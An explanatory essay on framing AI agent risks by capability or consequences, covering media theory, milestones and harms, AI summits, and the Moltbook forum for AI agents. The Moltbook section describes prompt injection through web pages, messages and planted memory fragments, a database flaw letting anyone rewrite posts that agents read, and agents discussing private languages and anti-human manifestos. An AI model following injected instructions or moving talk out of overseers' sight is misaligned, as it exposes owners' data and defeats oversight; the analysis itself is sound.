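# Capability or consequences: how public debate frames the risks of AI agents

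## What does it mean to judge AI by capability or by consequences?

People judge artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by its capability or by its consequences. Capability means what a system can do when someone sets it a task, as tests or demonstrations show. Consequences are the effects on people and institutions of building or using the system. Most serious writing on the subject mixes the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, begins its introduction with systems that pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine. Within a few lines it turns to the almost one billion people who use such systems, and to the malware that the systems' coding skill helps create. The distinction matters more now that companies sell AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems,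 with little human direction.

A hypothetical AI agent can move a billing system from one database to another, a job that takes a skilled engineer about twelve hours. One newspaper reports that the agent finished a twelve-hour job without help, that the previous record was a five-hour job, and that its developer expects it to handle jobs of a full working week by next year. Another reports that an electricity supplier with 40,000 customers has given the agent its administrator password without asking those customers. A manager with no database training can now rewrite every customer's account overnight, when she used to need one engineer to do the work and another to check it.

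These are the record story and the password story, and both are accurate. In the record story, twelve hours is a capability milestone, a level of capability that people see as a turning point, like a win over a human champion or the arrival of "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can outdo humans at any cognitive task). The password story is about a change in who can do what to whom, and it would be true even if the agent held no record.

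Researchers have not settled what counts as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents already in use, does not choose among the existing definitions. In Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that his field has for decades viewed all systems as agents, some of them very simple. The working definition above is close to the one in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Chinese and international experts. The contrast that *The 2025 AI Agent Index* draws between chatbots and agents is more useful than the exact wording of a definition. A chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code that it wrote, while an agent can cause harm directly, such as by hacking a website.

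### The chain from capability to consequence

Several steps lie between the twelve-hour record and any harm. In the billing case they might go like this:

1. Ability: the agent can move the database.
2. Access: the supplier's password lets the agent change or delete any record.
3. Deployment: the supplier runs the agent overnight on the live system, and nobody reads the changes.
4. Event: the agent deletes a table that looks like a duplicate. It holds the payment plans of 900 households in debt.
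5. Who bears the cost: the 900 households get demands for the full sum, and some lose their electricity.
6. Whether anyone can undo it: the supplier restores the table within a day and refunds the fees. It cannot undo a hospital admission that followed a night without heating.

The list adapts a causal chain from *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), which runs from development to diffusion, use, initial harm and then impact. The main changes are to give access its own line, because an agent acts with whatever permissions its user gives it, and to split impact into who bears it and whether it lasts.

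The cost to the households is an externality because it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Benefits can be externalities too. An outcome is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would cost far more than preventing it. Both ideas apply beyond electricity bills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers bear only some of the potential cost of the risks from general-purpose AI, and that nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, after its release.

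Governance means the laws, company rules, oversight and customs that decide who may build or use AI, how, and who answers for harm. It can act on any link. A rule might forbid the unattended overnight run, or settle in advance who compensates the households. Few rules cover that last question. Scientific American, writing when OpenAI was still planning its first agent release, asked whether the organisation or the algorithm is accountable when an agent signs a contract for an organisation and then breaks the terms. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) drew on interviews with 57 AI professionals, who also struggled to say who was responsible for AI's effects on society. Some blamed developers, more blamed the data, and when discussing trade-offs between values they consistently left the choice to somebody else. The interviewees came from LinkedIn events and were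 not a representative sample, but they build and sell the systems.

Someone who judges by capability starts at the first link and reasons forwards. This can give warning while there is still time to act, but it means guessing everything that happens between the test and the household. Judging by consequences means starting from the last three links and reasoning backwards from things that have already happened, so the judgement comes late. It can also overlook mistakes that are caught before they do harm. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident as an event that causes consequences such as physical injury, infringement of rights or property loss. If the supplier had noticed the deletion at six in the morning and restored the table before any letters went out, there would arguably have been no incident by that definition, although the agent, the password and the mistake would have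 been the same.

People who judge AI by capability or by consequences can easily overlook access and deployment. In the billing case, these were also the easiest places to prevent the harm, since working on a copy of the database, or having one engineer read the changes, would have stopped the letters. Some policy writing now gives more weight to these factors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an emerging guideline, shared across jurisdictions, that risk management should concentrate on agents' capabilities, autonomy and operating context rather than on individual tools or underlying models. A system's power, meaning what it is in a position to change, depends on the access it gets as well as on its capability.

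### Two frames

The record story and the password story present different problems and different remedies, which makes each of them a frame. The communication scholar Robert Entman gives the standard account of framing in *Framing* (1993). To frame something is to select some aspects of reality and make them more salient, that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can do up to four things: define a problem, name its cause, make a moral judgement and propose a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news, which identified foreign civil wars as problems and communist rebels as their cause, condemned atheistic aggression, and recommended American support for the other side.

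Here is one way to fill in the four functions for AI agents.

| Function | Capability frame | Consequence frame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Define the problem | Agents can do longer and longer jobs alone | Customers face changes to their accounts that they never agreed to |
| Name the cause | Technical progress: better models, more computing power | Decisions: the supplier shared its password, the developer sold the agent without limits |
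| Judge | By how far and how fast the systems have come | By who gains, who pays and who had a say |
| Propose a remedy | Test before release, and tie safety measures to levels of capability | Restrict access, require checks, compensate, make someone liable |

A frame need not perform all four functions, and the record story above barely performs one. It includes no cause and leaves readers to decide whether twelve hours is welcome or frightening, so a company can use it in an advertisement and a campaigner in a petition.

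Entman adds that what a frame omits may matter as much as what it includes. The record story omits the customers, while the password story omits the trend and the possibility that next year's agent will do week-long jobs under the same password.

Entman cites an experiment that shows how strong framing effects can be. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble, but 22 per cent did when the same option was described as resulting in 400 deaths.

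That result doesn't carry straight over to AI. The disease options gave the same facts in different words, but the record story and the password story contain different facts, so readers who come away with different worries may have learned different things. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, criticize framing research in general on these grounds. They argue that a study comparing a story on financial risks with a story on social consequences measures the effect of content and has little to do with presentation. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar go further, arguing that "framing" now covers such a wide range of media effects that it explains almost nothing. "Capability frame" and "consequence frame" are frames in Entman's broad sense, so experiments that compare them are open to the same objection.

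### What people think about, and how they think about it

Agenda setting differs from framing. It is the influence of coverage on which issues people think are important, rather than on what they think about them. The founding evidence comes from McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. During the 1968 American presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying. They also coded the political news in nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that served the town. For major news items, the emphasis in the coverage and in the voters' answers correlated at 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

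McCombs and Shaw did not claim to have proved an effect. They had compared voters as a group with the media as a group, and a correlation could mean that editors were following their readers. They thought this less likely because five of the nine outlets were national and none of the other four came from Chapel Hill.

Scheufele and Tewksbury argue that agenda setting affects whether we think about an issue, while framing affects how we think about it. Agenda setting works through memory, because an issue that gets a lot of coverage comes to mind easily. Framing works by suggesting that one idea bears on another, for example that the way to think about AI agents is to think about who holds the password. McCombs came to regard framing as a more detailed form of agenda setting, in which coverage raises the importance of particular aspects of an issue. On either view, the two effects can occur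 separately. Twenty stories about records could push AI up a list of public concerns without making readers any clearer about what to be concerned about. A single story about electricity bills could change how its readers think of agents, even if AI's place on the list stayed the same.

### Three questions in one argument

Arguments about capability and consequences tend to run together three questions: what gets attention, what predicts harm, and what should trigger action.

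Questions about attention, prediction and action need different evidence. Counting headlines can show what gets attention, but not what predicts harm. To find out what predicts harm, researchers have to compare test results with records of what happened afterwards, and both are inadequate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in practice. As for records, the World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Decisions about action depend on prediction, but also on the consequences of acting too early or too late, and on who bears them.

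Whether newspapers give records too much space, whether capability predicts harm, and whether to restrict capability are separate questions. Records might predict harm even if newspapers cover them far too much, and restricting capability could be a bad policy even if capability predicts harm rather well. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) explains that such restrictions are often blunt because they act a long way from the eventual misuse, whereas a later measure can take account of what somebody did with the system. Police likewise mostly find and punish crimes rather than pre-empt them. The paper allows exceptions, though, and points to the treaties that govern even the possession of chemical and biological weapons.

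Capability might be a poor predictor of harm and still be the right trigger for action, if the alternative is to wait for a disaster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the general problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may adopt useless or harmful measures if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, told Scientific American that by the time governments understand that agents could be dangerous, the agents may be worth too much money for anyone to stop them.

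The World Internet Conference recommends different measures for different kinds of harm. For harms that are frequent and spread fast, it prioritizes prompt response and containment. For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for tests before deployment and for capability thresholds, which are levels of capability, set in advance, that trigger predetermined safety measures when a system reaches them. Its reason for looking at capability is therefore entirely about consequences.

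### Catastrophic and everyday risks

People who fear catastrophe and people who worry about jobs and bias may each judge AI by capability or by consequences, so someone's opinion of benchmarks is a poor guide to how large a disaster that person expects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains examples of every combination.

In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. They were judging a catastrophic risk by the models' capability. Judgements by capability can also concern ordinary failures, such as invented facts, flawed code and misleading advice. For these, testers try to find out how often a system fails. According to the report, current techniques lower failure rates, but not enough for many high-stakes settings.

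Other people start from the catastrophe itself. Planners who stockpile vaccines or build networks to detect outbreaks early are preparing for the effects of a biological attack, and they don't need a view on which model might have helped the attacker. Some consequences are large only when added together. The report, which covers evidence up to December 2025, found no effect of AI on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in a few occupations exposed to AI, including writing.

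## How has public attention moved between milestones and harms?

Public attention to milestones and public attention to harms have overlapped, which fits poorly with the common account that the press celebrated milestones until about 2016, then discovered harms, then became alarmed about extinction in 2023. The most famous milestone of the 2010s and the most famous investigation of a biased algorithm came ten weeks apart, and the best-known letter of 2023 drew a public rebuttal within days. Official attention did swing for a while, though, and the declarations of the AI summits can be used to check how far.

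### Chess and Go

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in New York by 3½ games to 2½. Before the match Newsweek had put Kasparov on its cover with the words "The Brain's Last Stand", and most coverage also framed the contest as human against machine. The columnist Charles Krauthammer called his article on the result "Be Afraid". IBM preferred to emphasize business uses, suggesting that similar computers would help with drug discovery and financial modelling. Kasparov suspected that people had interfered and wanted a rematch, but IBM retired the machine.

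Deep Blue's win had few consequences outside chess, apart from publicity for IBM. The machine could examine about 200 million positions a second, but it could only play chess, and it was given access only to a chess game. Of the links in the billing case, it had only the first, the ability.

AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, also only played a game. In March 2016 in Seoul, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one, about a decade before many experts had expected it. This time governments responded. Within days South Korea announced about a trillion won of AI funding over five years (some $860 million at the time). In 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later described AlphaGo's victories as China's "Sputnik moment", though China may well have written such a plan anyway. AlphaGo had no practical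 use, but it seems to have helped move a great deal of public money into AI because officials took it as a sign of what would come next.

### The turn to present harms

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a score that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The reporters compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with what they did over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of black defendants had received a higher-risk score, against 23 per cent of white defendants. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending regardless of race.

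Both described the same data correctly. Researchers soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different recorded rates, no score can meet both standards unless it predicts perfectly. The dispute was therefore about which mistakes matter most and who should bear them, and a somewhat more accurate score would not have ended it.

Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued in *There Is a Blind Spot in AI Research*, published in Nature that October, that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. They wanted researchers to study how a system affects everyone it touches, from its design to its use. Their argument is an early version of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI causes now.

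Two years later Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The photographs showed 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of the darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of the lighter-skinned men. This capability test became one of the most influential pieces of evidence about harm because it broke down the average error rate to show whom the programs failed most often. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test, all three companies had cut their errors, but Amazon's program, which the first study had left out, misclassified about 31 per cent of the darker-skinned women. In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended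 police use of its system for a year.

Scholars who studied AI didn't feel that such work had changed the public story much. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews with 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. They thought the dominant stories presented AI as either a threat or a silver bullet, and that stories about everyday uses were missing because they are less sensational and bring in less advertising. The study didn't count the stories in circulation, and the paper acknowledges that the interviews are evidence of what insiders believed about them.

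### GPT-2: a milestone announced as a danger

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a research laboratory little known to the public, described GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. It released only a small version, explaining that the full model might help people produce misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam. OpenAI had briefed some journalists in advance, and soon there were headlines about an AI too dangerous to release.

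Other researchers suspected that OpenAI was seeking publicity. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear while making the work impossible to reproduce. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, titled his blog post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". By August, two recent graduates had trained a copy of the model. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far.

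It was reasonable to suspect that the warning about GPT-2 was publicity, since calling a product too dangerous to release implies that it is powerful. But the warning could also have been sincere. The nine quiet months before the full release are little evidence either way, because no one can know what an immediate full release would have led to, and stronger models did later fill the internet with machine-written spam. GPT-2 makes it hard to sort the history into milestone stories and harm stories, because its announcement was both.

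### The letters of 2023

The same mixture appears in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories set a capability trigger, asking all laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They justified the pause by possible consequences, namely propaganda, the automation of all jobs, and the loss of control of civilisation. Fortune (2023) opened its 29 March story with Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, two of more than 1,100 people who had signed by then.

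The letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of ever larger language models. Its authors were not flattered. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, pointed out in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what "more powerful" meant, which is a serious defect in a rule that depends on it. The authors' joint reply appeared on 31 March on the website of the DAIR Institute (2023), which Gebru had founded after leaving Google. They accused the signatories of "fearmongering and AI hype" and of ignoring three harms already under way:

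- companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that profit a few;
- synthetic media reproduce oppression and endanger the information people rely on;
- power is concentrating in a few hands, which makes social inequality worse.

Their claim that the letter addressed none of these harms is overstated. The signatories asked about propaganda, objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", and called for liability when AI causes harm. But the critics were right that the letter presents harms only as questions about what might happen, while the reply cites people already harmed, such as workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of these systems.

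The two groups disagreed less about remedies than their tone suggests. Both wanted ways to tell real media from synthetic, and wanted developers to answer for what they build. They differed more over the cause, which the signatories saw as a race towards machines that nobody can control. Gebru and her colleagues blamed companies pursuing profit, and thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" helped those companies escape responsibility. Neither group got its way at the time. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Musk, who had signed, launched his own AI company in July.

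In May 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, objected to the attention given to warnings about AI from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, when many experts had been warning of present risks for years. Two weeks later, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hinton and more than 350 others, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement mentions no benchmark, model or level of capability, and proposes no remedy beyond making the risk a global priority.

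By then the debate had moved on from milestones versus harms. People now disagreed about which harms to focus on and how far to trust forecasts of what future systems could do. In The Conversation on 21 June, Nuria Oliver, Bernhard Schölkopf and four other AI researchers called superhuman AI an even more speculative idea than general AI and asked for attention to tangible risks. The same month, Nature ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

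Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, gave the fullest answer. Both men had led Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they were defending their own field. They had two objections:

1. People can worry about two things at once, and the two kinds of risk are connected. If addictive algorithms damage mental health now, for example, society will cope less well with every later threat.
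2. The worse a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Nature had no body of expertise that could justify dismissing a risk to everyone alive, especially when some leading scientists in the field took it seriously.

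The second objection is a strong argument against anyone who calls the risk imaginary. It doesn't address the complaint about attention, because a risk can deserve study and still take up too much of the conversation. The first objection is about attention, but Price and Connelly assert it without evidence, and experiments are needed to test it.

Some campaigners had already stopped choosing between present harms and doomsday risks. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an August article for TIME, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued for discussing both. In October the Future of Life Institute joined the youth organisation Encode Justice in a letter on "present harms and emerging threats". By March 2026 the institute was gathering signatures for a declaration against replacing people with AI and "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions". The objection to concentrated power is very close to the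 third complaint that Gebru and her colleagues had made against the institute.

### From Safety to Action to Impact

Governments began their own series of meetings in November 2023 with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. A smaller meeting in Seoul followed in 2024, then the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026. The official texts show a less clear shift from fear of capability to concern about consequences than the summit names suggest.

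| Summit | Main concerns in the official text | Treatment of severe harm | Endorsed by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks from the most capable models, after a paragraph on bias, privacy and similar issues | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" is possible | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" | Developers of the most capable AI have a "particular responsibility" | 10 countries and the EU |
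| Paris, February 2025 | Access, energy, jobs, market concentration | A short paragraph on trust and safety, with no mention of catastrophe | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US or UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Adoption, skills, access to computing resources, growth | None | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, UK and China |

In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories called fairness, privacy, bias and accountability "critically important" before they turned to frontier AI, meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. But the agenda they agreed at the end covered only frontier risk. Six months later, the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) gave innovation and inclusivity the same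 priority as safety.

The Paris summit had a different focus as well as a different name. In the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers promised "a shift from science fiction to reality", much the same contrast that Mittelstadt and Wachter had drawn. In the final statement, published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories welcome an observatory for AI's energy use and urge countries to avoid market concentration. Both issues partly affect people outside the industry, so the official text now included present consequences, though it had much less on who should answer for them.

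The New Delhi declaration, published on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), treats "impact" as benefit, with sections on access, growth, science and skills. It never uses the words "risk", "harm" or "safety", but uses "voluntary" ten times. It does recognise AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources, and proposes more efficient systems and voluntary principles in response. Fortune (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

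Catastrophic harm, bias and accountability all appear in the Bletchley text, but in none of the three that followed. The officials who stopped writing about catastrophe didn't, on the whole, start writing about people like the defendants in Broward County. This doesn't fit the expectation that concern about present harms will grow once talk of catastrophe dies down. But it is only one series of diplomatic documents, and each host had its own aims. Many people hoped, for example, that the Indian meeting would help middle powers share in benefits that American and Chinese companies might otherwise keep.

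The change did not last everywhere. After the AI agent incidents of 2026, the UN Secretary-General and the prime minister of Barbados arranged a summit outside the series with "AI Safety" back in its name. Switzerland will host the next summit in the series in June 2027. Its government put innovation at the centre of the programme and wanted minimal regulation, but members of parliament from all six parliamentary groups demanded that the programme centre on global risks instead, as Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reported. One of them, Gerhard Andrey, has since written in Inside IT's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* that the government now supports their motion.

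### Does alarm fade when the bill arrives?

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs explained such reversals by arguing that public attention to a problem tends to pass through five stages. First, experts know about the problem but the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event causes alarm, along with confidence that society can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage, people gradually realise what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then declines as they grow discouraged, threatened or bored. Finally, the problem gets less attention than at its peak but more than before the alarm, partly because the institutions founded during the alarm survive.

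The years from 2023 to 2025 fit Downs's account well, at least among governments. Alarm peaked in the spring of 2023, and Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. By 2025, governments that wanted investment and feared falling behind saw the drawbacks of restraint. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that week, but it kept operating, as Downs would have predicted.

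The cycle fits the other episodes poorly. Deep Blue and AlphaGo presented no problem that anyone had to pay to solve, so the rising cost of a solution cannot explain why interest in them passed. Alarm over facial recognition led several companies to improve or withdraw their products rather than give up when they saw the cost. Downs also thought that problems were most likely to fade from attention if they were not intrinsically exciting, but AI produces a new spectacle every few months, and any of these can restart the alarm. In autumn 2026 European Union leaders met in Dublin for their first AI summit, mainly to discuss how to catch up with the United States and China. According to The Indian Express' *EU leaders seek to tackle challenges at first ever AI summit*, they met amid alarm over rogue agents, and Hinton was due to brief them.

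### Promises and warnings as ways to raise money

The sociology of expectations, an approach Mads Borup and colleagues set out in 2006, starts from the people who make claims about the future. Borup and colleagues argued that expectations about a technology attract interest and investment, give a project legitimacy, and coordinate people who might otherwise not cooperate. An expectation can do all this before anyone knows whether it is accurate. The historian Lee Vinsel added in 2021 that critics often accept a company's inflated claims about how powerful its product is, but say the product will ruin the world instead of saving it.

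This explains AlphaGo much better than Downs does, since South Korea was funding a future it expected. It also explains how a warning could benefit OpenAI in 2019, and why the heads of leading labs might sign a statement about extinction and continue their work. Warnings attracted public money as well. In April 2023 Britain announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models, which became its safety institute.

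The theory does not easily explain warnings that take resources away from the technology. *Gender Shades*, for example, gave IBM and Amazon no reason to expect more customers. The theory is also easy to apply selectively. Gebru's institute began with $3.7 million from charitable foundations, so if funding discredits a warning, it discredits warnings about present harms too. Price and Connelly advise treating attacks on the motives of people who raise an alarm as noise, unless those motives bear on their credibility. A company's motives do bear on its credibility when it warns about its own product, but someone still has to check whether the warning is true.

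The two theories also differ on whether attention should alternate. In Downs's cycle, attention to one problem fades and another problem takes its place. If promises and warnings both attract resources, more money and coverage for AI should produce more of both, and on the whole it did. The milestone and the exposé both arrived in 2016, and in 2023 the extinction statement prompted some of the most prominent articles by critics of doomsday talk. According to a UN envoy quoted in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, three national leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in 2017, and 135 did in 2026.

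That figure combines every kind of concern, and a few famous episodes can't show how attention was divided among them. Present harms could have received more attention every year while their share fell relative to extinction risk, or the reverse. Only counts of coverage over time can show which happened.

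## What did people see in Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?

Moltbook is an online forum, laid out like Reddit, on which only AI agents are supposed to post. It opened in late January 2026. Within a week, well-known technologists had compared it to the beginnings of superhuman AI, and security researchers were telling people to keep their computers away from it. Researchers have since studied the posts closely enough to check many of both groups' claims.

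### A personal agent and a place to send it

Most of the agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, earlier called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, open-source software that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger built to help manage his own digital life. A user installs it on a computer, links it to a chatbot, and lets it keep a calendar, shop, read files and send emails or WhatsApp messages. On 29 January, the security company Palo Alto Networks warned that the agent needs its owner's passwords, browser history and files to work as designed (Ma, 2026, *Moltbook, a social network where AI agents hang together*).

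The worry was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combined ability to see private data, read text from strangers and send messages out. OpenClaw agents can do all three. They also keep notes between sessions, so an attacker can plant an instruction in harmless-looking pieces that the agent puts together later.

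Matt Schlicht, an entrepreneur, wanted his AI agent to do more than answer emails. Around 28 January, he and the agent built Moltbook, a forum for agents to use when they had no other tasks. He said he wrote none of the code. Once its owner tells it to join, an agent reads recent posts every few hours and may post or comment.

By 30 January about 150,000 agents had registered. Five days after Schlicht began work, Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents and more than 124,000 posts in nearly 15,000 forums, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. Far fewer agents were active. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which used posts collected from the 100 largest forums over 23 days, found that the daily number of active agents peaked at 12,029 on 31 January.

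### The posts that spread

Screenshots from Moltbook soon spread to other social networks. One agent had opened a "Church of Molt" for a religion called Crustafarianism, with 63 seats left for prophets. Others discussed whether they were conscious, wrote manifestos against humanity, or proposed a private language that people couldn't read.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the activity on Moltbook "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean a period in which AI improves so fast that people can no longer keep up. Elon Musk wrote of the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Karpathy was struck that agents were discussing how to speak privately. But the screenshots he shared were fake, according to Platformer, and several similar posts seem to have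 been advertisements for commercial services.

Karpathy soon called Moltbook a "dumpster fire" and urged people not to run such agents on their own computers. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* that he had tried the system only on an isolated machine, and "even then I was scared". The press described this as backtracking, but he had only partly retreated. In the same post, late on 30 January, he argued that nobody had ever connected so many capable agents, each with its own data and tools, and that the effects of such networks would be hard to foresee.

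### An unlocked database

On 31 January, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz looked through the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser and within minutes found a key to the site's database. Such keys can safely be public if the database restricts what each visitor can see, but Moltbook's didn't. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that anyone on the internet could have read login tokens for 1.5 million agents, some 35,000 email addresses, and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys to accounts with OpenAI and other services.

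Anyone could also rewrite any post, and the researchers changed one to prove it. This was the more serious flaw, because agents with access to their owners' email and files would read the altered posts. Moltbook fixed the last security flaw a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted it.

The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Wiz concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". Roytburg went further and reported that the vast majority of the agents were not autonomous. That doesn't follow, because one person can set 88 agents running and never look at them again. The average is also misleading. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Gal Nagli of Wiz had told his own agent to register a million accounts. If the 1.5 million included those accounts, everyone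 else owned about 29 each. Either way, the number of registered agents, which had made Moltbook look like a milestone, measured very little.

Wiz published its findings on 2 February. Four days later, Fortune ran Huamani's article under a headline about agents that "start their own religion and plot to overthrow humans", although most of the experts she quoted were worried about security rather than the plotting.

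### Who wrote the posts?

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate what agents posted by themselves from what people had told them to post, using only the timing of the posts. An agent left alone wakes on a schedule, so it should post at regular intervals, whereas people prompt their agents at irregular times. Li measured regularity by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one that posts four times in 15 minutes and once more two days later scores well above 1.

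Li collected 226,938 posts from the first two weeks. Of the 55,932 accounts, only 9,838 had posted the five times the method required. Li classed 15.3 per cent of these as autonomous (a score below 0.5) and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced (above 1), and left the rest undecided. Li then traced six viral themes to the first account that posted about each, and compared how common the themes were before and after a shutdown of the site in early February.

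| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in share after the shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Manifestos against humanity | Undecided | 7.2-fold |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classifiable | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Not classifiable | 1.6-fold |

Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven", but the data don't support so strong a claim. None of the four first accounts that could be classified was autonomous, but few accounts were, and four picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time. Li also takes the falls as a sign that people had been sustaining the themes. Yet talk of "my human", a phrase from the site's own instructions to agents, fell further than talk of consciousness or Crustafarianism.

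The threshold for autonomy is also strict. An agent that checks the site every four hours and, without prompting, posts at random on half of its visits would score about 0.7, which counts as undecided. It would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits to count as autonomous.

Li's main check on the method was the shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, against 36.9 per cent overall, and Li infers that people were behind the irregular ones. But an owner who logs an agent in quickly may just be attentive. Elsewhere, Li explains a high share of regular accounts in the days after the restart by claiming the opposite, that these agents came back before people did.

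The evidence of staging is better for individual posts. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about advanced AI, who found that several of the most viral screenshots either traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. Still, agents probably wrote much of the strange material unprompted. The blogger Scott Alexander connected his own agent, and it wrote posts much like the others. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, told Huamani that this was unsurprising, because the models behind the agents have learned from both Reddit and science fiction. A post about machine consciousness is therefore roughly what one would expect from an agent left to itself, and very weak evidence that the agent is conscious.

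Dube and colleagues question whether authorship must be either human or autonomous. They inspected OpenClaw's code and found that what an agent writes depends mainly on the text the software gives the model each time, including an identity file, standing instructions and whatever the agent has just read. The owner usually sets up the identity file, so an agent may post about its soul every four hours because its owner once described it as a philosopher.

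### Real exposure, ordinary technology

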